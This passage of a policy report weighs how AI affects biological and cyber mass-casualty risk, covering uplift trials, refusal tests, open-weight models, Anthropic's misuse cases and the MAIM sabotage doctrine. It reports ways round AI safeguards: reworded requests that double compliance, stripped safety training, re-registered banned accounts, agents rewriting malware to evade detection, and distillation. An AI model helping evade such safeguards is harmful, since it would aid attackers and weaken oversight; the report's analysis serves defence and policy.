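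Defenders can let enemies see their vaccine factories and hospitals, which is an advantage over guards and informers, whose methods have to stay secret. But enemies can also see weaknesses. Anyone who watched the United States struggle with COVID-19 and then cut its public health budget could reasonably doubt that it would contain an attack. If one country is well prepared, an attacker may pick a less prepared one.

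Rivals may see a country's vaccine preparations as a threat, because vaccines would also protect that country from its own biological weapons. Sharing vaccines and disease surveillance data with rivals would help reduce their suspicion.

A RAND paper summarised in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* concludes that biology currently favours the attacker, and that defenders' one advantage is better access to money, equipment and open science. Defenders can use that advantage to build resilience while they still have it.

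### Matching the measure to the attacker

RAND (2026) studied how to prevent biological attacks that use AI. The researchers assessed what different kinds of attacker could do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, and how nine measures would hinder them. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the measures fall into four groups: managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attackers from starting. Steph Guerra, the RAND study's lead author, said that no single measure would be bulletproof.

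RAND found that controls on information and materials might stop individuals with few resources. These controls might not stop sophisticated groups and states, so they have to be convinced that an attack would have too many downsides or achieve too little. Like the Belfer report, the study counts public health preparations as a form of deterrence. The table combines these findings with the cases in earlier sections. Its entries are rough judgements, and the column for insiders does not come from RAND.

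| Measure | Individual with few resources | Skilled insider | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding materials and screening DNA orders | May stop him | Weak, because he has access already | Weak |
| Detecting preparations | Helps if he has to buy things or talks | Depends on colleagues who notice | Mostly a job for spies and defectors |
| Vaccines and surveillance | Less harm, little deterrence | Less harm, little deterrence | Can deter if the state wants a military advantage |

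Guerra told Axios that much biological data is open because biologists collect it to cure diseases, and restricting it could slow their work. She proposed tiers of access, in which only legitimate scientists could use the most easily misused data. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so the change would mostly affect universities and research institutes. She also said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, which is an argument for building these controls before they are urgently needed.

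RAND studied only events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about seven million confirmed deaths. Blowback should deter most states from an attack of this size before any of the nine measures does. It would not deter people who want everyone dead, but so far they have been among the least capable. For smaller attacks, blowback should deter states less and the nine measures may matter more, because a state could hope to keep the harm outside its own borders.

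In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk-chain model. They think AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and that states and terrorist groups get too little attention. Nelson's model supports this view as long as an attack still takes many steps. If an attack came to need only two or three, the current attention to lone attackers would be justified.

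## AI and the gap between motive and skill

AI might remove some of the steps in an attack that require skill, which would make weak actors more dangerous. In January 2026, Dario Amodei warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this could undo a restraint people have relied on without noticing. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, so he knows the technology well but also has a commercial interest in how powerful it appears.

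### Amodei's argument

Amodei's argument has roughly these premises:

1. Killing on a large scale takes both the wish to do it and the ability.
2. Only a small number of highly trained people have had the ability.
3. Those people have rarely had the wish, because the training selects for discipline and gives them a career to lose.
4. AI could guide an untrained person through the whole process.
5. Some untrained people do want to kill on that scale.

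He concludes that, without new safeguards, one of them will sooner or later carry out an attack. He says he would bet against this happening as soon as it becomes possible, but he worries about the cumulative risk across millions of people over several years.

A virologist with a good job has a large L, the loss from punishment in the first section's decision rule. Years of training also give colleagues time to notice something wrong. Amodei acknowledges exceptions, including Theodore Kaczynski, Bruce Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo, but points out that none of them used a contagious disease.

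The evidence that skilled people are less willing to kill is weaker than it looks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, and that biological attacks are still extremely rare. But if one person in a million were willing to carry out such an attack, regardless of education, the roughly 250,000 people who earn these doctorates over 25 years would include only 0.25 willing people on average. Attacks by biologists would therefore be rare even if biologists were as willing as everyone else. Education also clearly doesn't rule out mass murder, since many jihadists who carried out major attacks had been to university.

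The premise about AI is more of a forecast. Amodei compared the help he had in mind to technical support, in which someone patient answers questions and fixes mistakes over weeks or months. He thought models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, produce a biological weapon from start to finish.

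### Bostrom's small remainder

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that physicists had discovered an easy way to release nuclear energy, so that anyone could destroy a city using ordinary materials. Most people would never do this, but Bostrom thought that any large population contains a few who would, even if they suffered greatly for it. He called them the "apocalyptic residual". If the weapon were easy enough to make, they would very likely devastate civilisation unless somebody could stop nearly all of them in advance.

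Bostrom left open whether such a technology exists, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a black one. By "devastation" he meant something like the death of 15 percent of the world's population, a much higher threshold than this report uses.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on Amodei's claim that skilled people are unusually peaceful. It does require destruction to be easy for almost anyone, and no biological or chemical weapon has come close to making it so. His suggested remedies, which include very extensive policing and surveillance, are also much harder to accept than his premises. He recognised that a government with that much power over its citizens would be dangerous in other ways.

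### The arithmetic

Suppose, with invented figures, that 30,000 people have the skill to make a mass-casualty weapon and that one person in a million would use one. There is then about a 3 percent chance that even one of the 30,000 would. If AI gives the same skill to 30 million people, about 30 of them would.

Now suppose that fear of punishment, family and conscience deter 99 percent of the 30. Even that would leave an expected 0.3 attackers, ten times as many as before AI, and about a 26 percent chance of at least one. Getting back to 0.03 would require deterring 99.9 percent. A restraint that fails with one person in a hundred may therefore be inadequate once millions of people have the skill, even if it was good enough when very few did.

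This estimate depends on the one-in-a-million rate, which nobody has measured for a motive this rare. If the rate were one in 100 million, 30 million capable people would include an average of 0.3 would-be attackers, before accounting for deterrence.

The example also assumes the motive is equally common at every level of skill. If trained people are ten times less willing than others, as Amodei's argument suggests, there were only 0.003 would-be attackers before AI, and the increase is 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold. If trained people are ten times more willing, perhaps because some of them trained in order to attack, there were 0.3, and the increase is about 100-fold. The link between motive and skill has very little effect on the total after AI, which is roughly 30 in every case because newcomers make up nearly all of it.

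The assumption that good advice is the same as ability is much more doubtful. An untrained person with a perfect adviser still has to work for months, find materials and a place to work, and learn to do things by hand. The next table lists invented odds of overcoming each obstacle, which are higher for the trained group.

| | 30,000 trained people | 30 million people with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers | 0.03 | 30 |
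| Chance of persisting | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of getting materials and a laboratory | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the work succeeds | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Expected successful attacks | 0.0015 | 0.015 |

The danger from newcomers is now ten times that from trained people, rather than a thousand times. If newcomers' chance of success were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the two groups would be equally dangerous. AI can also help trained people, and a disgruntled virologist would need less help than a novice. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

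The gap between getting advice and being able to act on it is smaller for cyberattacks, because a model can write and run the code itself. Amodei says that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale. He still worries less about them than about biology, because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

### A trial in a real laboratory

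Researchers can directly study only a few of the numbers in the table, including the chance that the work succeeds. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work.

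Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work. Their 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. The chatbots' safety filters were switched off, so the trial measured the models' abilities without the restrictions companies normally impose.

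Four people with chatbots (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, so there was no sign that AI helped on the main measure. In the chatbot group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The chatbot group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

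This is the best evidence available, but it can't show that AI makes no difference. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the chatbot group to finish. Outside experts and skilled forecasters also expected far more people in both groups to succeed than did, and expected the chatbot group to do clearly better.

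The trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate steps into a complete project. The trial may also have understated what AI can do. Participants had four hours of training with chatbots, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and there seems to be no published trial of this size that uses models from 2026.

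### Better answers on a screen

AI helps beginners much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biological training difficult problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those who could use chatbots were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The chatbot users also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, but they had an advantage, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

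The chatbots often did better alone than when beginners used them, which means many people were not getting the best results from them. Uplift could therefore grow even if the models stopped improving, as people learn to use them better. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards, although the information they needed for a test is not the same as instructions for a weapon.

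A fourfold gain on computer-based tasks is compatible with a gain of perhaps 1.4-fold in a laboratory, because laboratory work also requires practical skill. A lack of that skill slowed Soviet weapons factories and caused Aum's biologists to fail. In the table above, a 1.4-fold gain would raise the newcomers' chance of success from 0.05 to 0.07.

Forecasters also think that laboratory skill is only part of the problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI. This is an informed guess rather than a measurement, but it implies that other obstacles would offset much of the gain.

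### What AI companies have concluded

AI companies test their models for this kind of uplift and set thresholds at which they add protection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety, report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas. The range that Hong and colleagues found plausible for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling.

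In December 2025 OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, Transformer reports. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the protections it uses for models that might give such help, but judged that the model did not need the next level of protection. It said it was unsure how results on its tests translated into real attacks. Experts who tried to get weapons help from the newest models found that the models sped up experts' research but tended to mislead beginners with flattery, missing detail and poor judgement. Both companies have since released more capable models.

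"We could not rule it out" is a reason for caution, but it is a weaker claim than "we found it". Outsiders can't easily check either one, because companies and governments keep the most sensitive tests secret. A company may also want to advertise how powerful its product is. But Amodei says that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with weapons make up close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models, which suggests that the concern is more than advertising.

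### How terrorists use AI now

The most detailed account of an armed group's use of AI is based on 57 interviews that Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-eastern Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (2026) summarises her findings. Both main factions had set up special AI units, which ordinary fighters could consult only through their commanders. The units used well-known chatbots to troubleshoot weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and review failures. Trainers linked to Islamic State brought laptops and taught selected commanders how to use them. The units had between five and 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

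One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Accidents have always restrained amateur bomb-makers, so in the decision rule, greater accuracy lowers c, the cost of trying, as well as raising the chance of success.

Most of what the group did with AI was conventional. In one case, fighters asked a chatbot how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around army bases, then practised until they could. Some of the former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but neither faction has acquired any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, ADF Magazine reports.

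Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks, and HSToday says she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and fighters who had just been given a chatbot might credit it with improvements that came from experience. The accounts also mostly concern 2023 and 2024, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved since. Even so, the interviews suggest that terrorists use AI for more than propaganda. DW reports that researchers believe JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali, has used AI to help modify drones.

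### Terrorists' preference for reliable weapons

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin doubt that chatbots will transform what terrorists can do. They found that terrorists usually prefer accessible and reliable technology. Terrorists have quickly adopted new ways of communicating, from newspapers to live video, but they mostly attack with whatever is cheap and at hand. Nobody has shown a workable way to turn a chatbot's answers into a new kind of weapon. Sceptics also recall that warnings before the invasion of Iraq about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and later warnings about destructive cyberterrorism, did not come true.

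CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* reports that guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and that members of terrorist groups are seldom elite scientists or engineers. Boko Haram fits that pattern, since it adopted AI quickly and used it to get better at what it was already doing.

The weakness in this argument is that reliability can change. Terrorists avoid biological weapons partly because the weapons usually fail, so a tool that made them more reliable would give terrorists less reason to avoid them. Past false alarms are also weak evidence on this point, since no earlier tool offered step-by-step help to people without training. The sceptics have a stronger case about materials and practice, where Hong and colleagues' trial mostly supports them.

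Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that the people AI would help most may not want to carry out a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, does not resemble the military fantasies that appeal to many violent people, and is hard to aim at specific people. It might also take months of patient work, which most disturbed individuals could not manage. He calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives change and ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, have been willing to prepare for a long time.

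His reply only partly works. The hijackers were restrained by belonging to an organisation whose leaders worried about their supporters. A loner would not feel that restraint but usually lacks the hijackers' patience. Someone with both a loner's indifference and a hijacker's patience would be dangerous. Such people are rarer than either type, but Amodei is right that one could be enough.

### What safeguards can do

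Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Because people can find ways around these refusals, some companies add separate filters that scan conversations and block answers about biological weapons. Both are forms of denial. They reduce the chance of success, p, by withholding help, and increase the burden of trying, c, by wasting an attacker's time.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) tested how well AI models refuse requests related to terrorism in general. The London non-profit put almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist cases to 27 leading models, which fully refused 57 percent of the time. About a third of the responses gave help beyond what a web search would easily find, and rewording a request without changing its technical content could more than double the share of answers that complied. Tech Against Terrorism also counts more than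 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which attackers or plotters used AI as an assistant.

These results concern mostly ordinary weapons, where companies have put less effort into safeguards. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, complains that AI companies concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect everyday terrorism. A model that answers too freely about firearms might still refuse questions about viruses. The test also covered only what the models wrote, not whether anyone could have acted on it, and "linked to" 70 deaths does not mean that AI caused them. Still, an attacker can choose the most permissive model. If ten models each independently refused a request 90 percent of the time, the chance that at least one would help would be 65 percent.

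If companies required users to identify themselves, they could, for example, give full answers to a verified virologist but not to an anonymous customer. It would also be harder for someone whose account had been closed to open a new one, as Boko Haram's trained members did when necessary.

Monitoring also raises an attacker's chance of being identified and punished, because anyone who asks a company's model for help leaves a record that investigators could search after an attack. That should worry people who count on anonymity, like the people who sent ricin letters to President Obama. It would have done little to find Ivins, if he was guilty, because he needed no advice. Someone who expects to die won't care about records either, but monitoring might still work as denial if it lets the police reach him before the attack.

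To do that, the company has to identify the right person. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. A check that wrongly flagged one user in 100,000 would produce 7,000 innocent suspects, many of them students and scientists. Monitoring also means that companies read or scan private conversations. Many people reasonably dislike this, and closer monitoring gives privacy-minded users more reason to go elsewhere.

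All these safeguards should work best on impatient people with little skill, who are the people AI would add to the number of possible attackers. They work less well on organised groups. Former Boko Haram members described refusals as an inconvenience that trained users could get around. No law requires companies everywhere to keep their filters, and Amodei fears that some will drop them to save money, putting more careful companies at a disadvantage.

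### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish models that anyone can download and run on their own computer. These models are useful for research and for people who do not want to send private data to a company, but most safeguards depend on a company controlling access to the model. When someone runs a downloaded model, no company checks who they are, keeps a record or can close their account. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that a government worried about a closed model has a "control lever", because one operator can restrict or withdraw it. No single operator can do this once thousands of people have copied a model.

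A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training after it is published, but users can remove it. Tech Against Terrorism tested two downloadable models whose safety training had been removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. It found that being open or closed did not determine which unmodified models were safest, so the problem with open models is that people can modify them after release.

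In the table, newcomers with AI were expected to carry out 0.015 successful attacks. If safeguards stopped 95 percent of them, that number would fall to 0.00075, half the figure for trained people before AI. But if half of the newcomers could switch to an equally good unprotected model, it would fall only to about 0.008. Better safeguards on the closed models would then lower it very little, because nearly all of the remaining danger would come from people using the unprotected model.

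Downloadable models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. Safeguards on the leading models therefore delay access to a dangerous ability until a downloadable model acquires it. Governments could use that time to improve DNA screening and disease surveillance, which work regardless of which model an attacker used.

David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, suggested to Transformer that developers leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of their models' training data. A model can't reveal what it never learned, even when someone runs it on their own computer. This would make the models less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. A determined user with the right data could try to teach a model the missing material, but that would take more skill than most users have, so the measure would still stop many novices.

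Specialised biology programs, which predict the shape of proteins or design new ones, are mostly free to download too. Transformer reports that researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found no relationship between how open such programs are and how much harm they could do. For now, people without training find the programs confusing. Richard Moulange of the Centre expects that within a few years AI agents will start to run them for users and explain the results in ordinary language. If that happens with models people run at home, a novice could get expert help without any company knowing, though he would still have to buy supplies, and the sellers could see his orders.

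## AI in the hands of states

A government that wants a biological weapon can already employ virologists, while a novice would need AI to do their work. It also has laboratories, money and an official reason to handle dangerous microbes. The threat of retaliation can restrain it because it still has territory and power to lose.

Better advice from AI may help a state less than it helps a novice. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, removing steps from an attack barely changed strong actors' chances of success, which were already high. A state would gain more from AI that made possible a weapon less likely to harm its own people or be traced back to it.

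Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values a successful biological attack at 100 and has a 0.8 chance of success. It expects 80 in harm from blowback and a 0.5 chance of a punishment that would do it 200 in harm. The expected value of attacking is then 80 − 80 − 100 = −100. If AI raises the chance of success to 0.9, the expected value is still −90. If AI instead cuts the harm from blowback to 20 and the chance of punishment to 0.2, the expected value rises to 80 − 20 − 40 = 20.

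### State biological programmes

The US State Department's 2025 report on arms control compliance assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. It was less definite about China and Iran, saying that China had done work with possible weapons uses and that Iran had not given up its intention to do offensive research. All four governments deny breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

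Most of the evidence for these assessments is secret. American claims about Iraq in 2003 were wrong, which is a reason for caution, though American suspicions about the Soviet Union were correct. In October 2024 the Washington Post published satellite photographs of new buildings at Sergiev Posad, a Russian military site where the Soviet Union worked on smallpox weapons. Some of the buildings looked like high-security laboratories, but countries also need such laboratories for defence.

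It is even harder to tell whether AI has helped any of these programmes, because the same research can lead to a drug or a weapon. In 2025 scientists at Los Alamos, an American government laboratory, trained an AI system to predict how the nerve toxins of sea snails act on human cells, which could help develop antidotes. Chinese researchers then drew on this work to build their own tool for designing toxins. The American government was alarmed, and the Chinese researchers said they only wanted to develop medicines, according to a summary of a Guardian analysis on the Greek news site enikos.gr.

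### Five cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence before.

In May 2026 an Anthropic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform later used other companies' models for questions that Claude would refuse.

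Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited this person to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that those models had mostly given clerical help. But labels in the data suggested that the research group probably had samples of the virus. In the third case, Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, took about an hour to draft a whole grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The project's stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene, and the filters did not block the drafting.

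The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and both researchers described mainly medical goals. One researcher belonged to a state-supported programme. The other worked for a national research programme and told Claude to refer vaguely to a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins in progress reports.

Anthropic established that the users were working scientists who had hidden their locations, and that several had links to state or military institutions. It did not show that any of them wanted a weapon, and it says it is not claiming that they intended harm. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot check its reading of the evidence.

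The secrecy is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic bars users in these countries and even a scientist there seeking help with a cancer drug would have to hide his location. The vague progress reports are harder to explain, though a researcher might have wanted to protect an unpublished result. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

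Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, considers experienced teams with good laboratories the most serious current concern. She thinks AI amplifies their expertise but doesn't remove the need for it, enikos.gr reports. The five cases fit her view, since all the users already knew their subjects. But a company looking for suspicious biology is more likely to notice a virologist who writes thousands of messages than a novice who gives up after an afternoon.

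Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, put more emphasis on amateurs in his annual speech on 13 October. He said the possible misuse of AI he gave most weight to was its potential to "change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons", which he described as "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He worried that people with little skill might gain dangerous knowledge if safeguards failed, and separately that AI might generate new pathogens. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that MI5 has set up a centre to assess threats from AI, and that its caseload of threats from foreign states has quadrupled in ten years. McCallum presented no evidence that any state was using AI to make a biological weapon.

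### Blowback, secrecy and AI

A weapon that affected only the enemy would remove most of the blowback that has made biological weapons unattractive. Such a weapon is speculative, and the strongest published result concerns viruses that infect only bacteria. According to enikos.gr's summary of a New York Times analysis, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the AI model Evo 2 to generate hundreds of thousands of virus genomes, 16 of which led to working viruses. The developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the model's training data.

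Designing a virus that grows in a dish of bacteria is much easier than designing one that spreads through one country's people and spares their neighbours. Human populations overlap too much genetically for such a selective virus to look feasible. A weapon against a crop or a breed of livestock is more plausible, because farmers often grow nearly identical plants over large areas.

A vaccine to protect the attacker's own people is more plausible than a disease that selectively harms the enemy. Researchers have used computers to design parts of vaccines, including a COVID-19 vaccine that South Korea approved in 2022. AI could shorten this design work, but design was not usually the hardest part to hide. An attacker would still have to test and manufacture the vaccine, and a mass vaccination campaign would still attract attention.

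Nobody has publicly shown that AI can make an engineered microbe untraceable. A design unlike any laboratory's earlier work would plausibly defeat software used to identify laboratories by their design habits. But the microbe would also look artificial, and investigators would know that only a few countries could have made it. A government that wanted to deny responsibility might do better with a naturally occurring disease. Anthropic made this point about chikungunya, which already circulates widely enough that an attack could pass for an ordinary outbreak.

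AI might also let a government run a weapons programme with fewer people, which would make leaks less likely. If each member of staff had a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the programme in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 percent with a staff of 1,000 and about 10 percent with a staff of 100. The Soviet programme was far larger than either, but many of its staff did not know what their work was for.

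AI could plausibly shrink the parts of a biological weapons programme that people do on computers, such as design and data analysis. It is less likely to shrink the work of growing, testing and producing a microbe, where Ouagrham-Gormley still considers practical skill decisive. Using AI can also expose a programme, as the scientists who used Claude discovered. A careful government would therefore run its own model, but it would have to do without the best foreign ones.

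AI could strengthen some restraints too. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI system for checking compliance. He gave few details. Software might pick out odd patterns in trade, publications and satellite images, but inspectors would still have to visit a laboratory to see what work was being done there.

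Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that today's chatbots had a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but that models built for biology could change that. For now, governments have much the same main reasons not to use biological weapons as they had before chatbots.

### Volt Typhoon and access held in reserve

Governments already use AI heavily in cyberattacks, where the weapon is software and can be tested on a computer. Anthropic describes a hacking operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments say belongs to Russian intelligence. When security software detected one of the hackers' programs, AI agents rewrote the program until it was no longer detected. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They stole information but did not try to destroy anything.

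Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that the United States says works for the Chinese state. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that the group had entered the networks of organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept access to some for at least five years. It mostly used the networks' own administrative tools, which made it hard to notice. The agencies saw little value for ordinary spying in many of these targets, and concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war.

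A government has to prepare such access early because it can't count on breaking into a power company in the week a war starts. If it used the access in peacetime, the victim would find the intruders, repair the weakness and perhaps retaliate, and engineers might end the blackout within hours. In the decision rule from the first section, the best alternative to attacking, V, is to keep the access until it would matter more. If China invaded Taiwan, the value of waiting would fall, and the restraint might weaken.

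China denies any connection with Volt Typhoon. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, and that the Americans present took this as a warning about Taiwan. If so, the access was of some use to China as a threat, but only after the United States had discovered it and begun removing the hackers. Such access is a poor deterrent because the enemy has to know about it to be deterred, and may then remove it. The United States has done similar things. According to a 2019 New York Times report, it placed software inside Russia's power grid.

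Some apparent restraint may be inability. Access to a company's office network does not by itself give hackers control of its generators, and the hackers may not have known whether their access would work. Russia has shown less restraint towards Ukraine, which could not retaliate in kind. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for up to six hours. In 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine, which spread worldwide and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. It also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft, so cyberweapons, too, can harm the state that releases them.

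### Who else could do the same

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. In May a newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in some attempts.

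These tests suggest that a small group with such a model could break into a weakly defended company without a team of experts. They are much weaker evidence that the group could do what Volt Typhoon did, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Staying hidden in real networks for five years requires patience, and causing a long blackout requires knowledge of how particular equipment fails.

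Anthropic has not made its Mythos models available to the general public, and it found no malicious cyber operations that used them. But criminals needed only its less capable models to steal data from thousands of organisations through a software supplier. One group also claimed it could control the current in home electric-car chargers. The criminals sometimes used AI accounts stolen from legitimate customers.

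Limits on access to AI models may delay criminals and terrorists, but they will do much less to restrain a state that trains its own. Other developers can also copy some of a restricted model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Anthropic made this attribution itself and competes with Alibaba. If it is right, a model's abilities can spread to copies that lack its safeguards.

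### How close cyberattacks have come to mass casualties

No single cyberattack is known to have killed even dozens of people. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. A hospital trust later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals led to the deaths of 42 to 67 elderly or disabled patients between 2016 and 2021, spread over many attacks.

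Attacks on infrastructure have caused fewer known deaths. In January 2024, hackers cut off the heating in about 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for nearly two days in freezing weather, but no deaths were reported. McCallum mentioned a destructive cyberattack on a British energy generator but did not say that it had hurt anyone.

The Texas power failure of February 2021 suggests how far cyberattacks on power grids are from causing mass casualties. Cold weather left more than 4.5 million homes without electricity, some for days. The state counted 246 deaths, and some researchers think there were several times as many. To kill thousands, a cyberattack would probably have to cause a longer failure over a larger area, in extreme weather, and prevent repairs. A state might manage that in wartime. But an attack that killed that many people would invite the same kind of retaliation as a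 bombing campaign, so a state already willing to fight a major war is the most likely to try it.

### Threatening to sabotage AI

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a state with AI far better than everyone else's might be able to dominate its rivals permanently, so those rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because every government can foresee this, none should attempt it. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and thought it already described the great powers' position.

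Although its name recalls mutual assured destruction, MAIM relies on denial instead of punishment. Rivals would first spy, then covertly damage the software or equipment used to train the AI. If that failed, they could attack its power supply or bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to build data centres away from cities, so that such an attack would kill fewer people.

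Since the sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, rivals need to know how far it has got. Jason Ross Arnold, an American political scientist, argued that they may be unable to tell. Satellites can count buildings and estimate their electricity use, but they can't detect a better algorithm. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is close to dominance. Its spies would raise the alarm 80 percent of the time if the rival were close, and 10 percent of the time if it were not. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is close is only about 30 percent, so a government that attacked in response would be wrong more than twice as often as it was right.

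Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to critics that the largest AI projects are hard to hide, because they need enormous data centres and many employees whom foreign spies can recruit or hack. Rivals would therefore probably know that a project existed, but they might not be able to judge its progress, which may be hard even for the people working on it.

A threat also has to specify what will trigger it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, objected that a "bid for dominance" was too vague and might become clear only when it was too late to stop. He wanted an earlier and more definite line. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at letting AI carry out AI research without people, so that each system builds a better successor. This is clearer, but companies are automating their research gradually, and there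 may be no identifiable day on which they cross the line. Nuclear deterrence has worked with vague lines, though a nuclear attack is much easier to recognise than a change in how a company does research.

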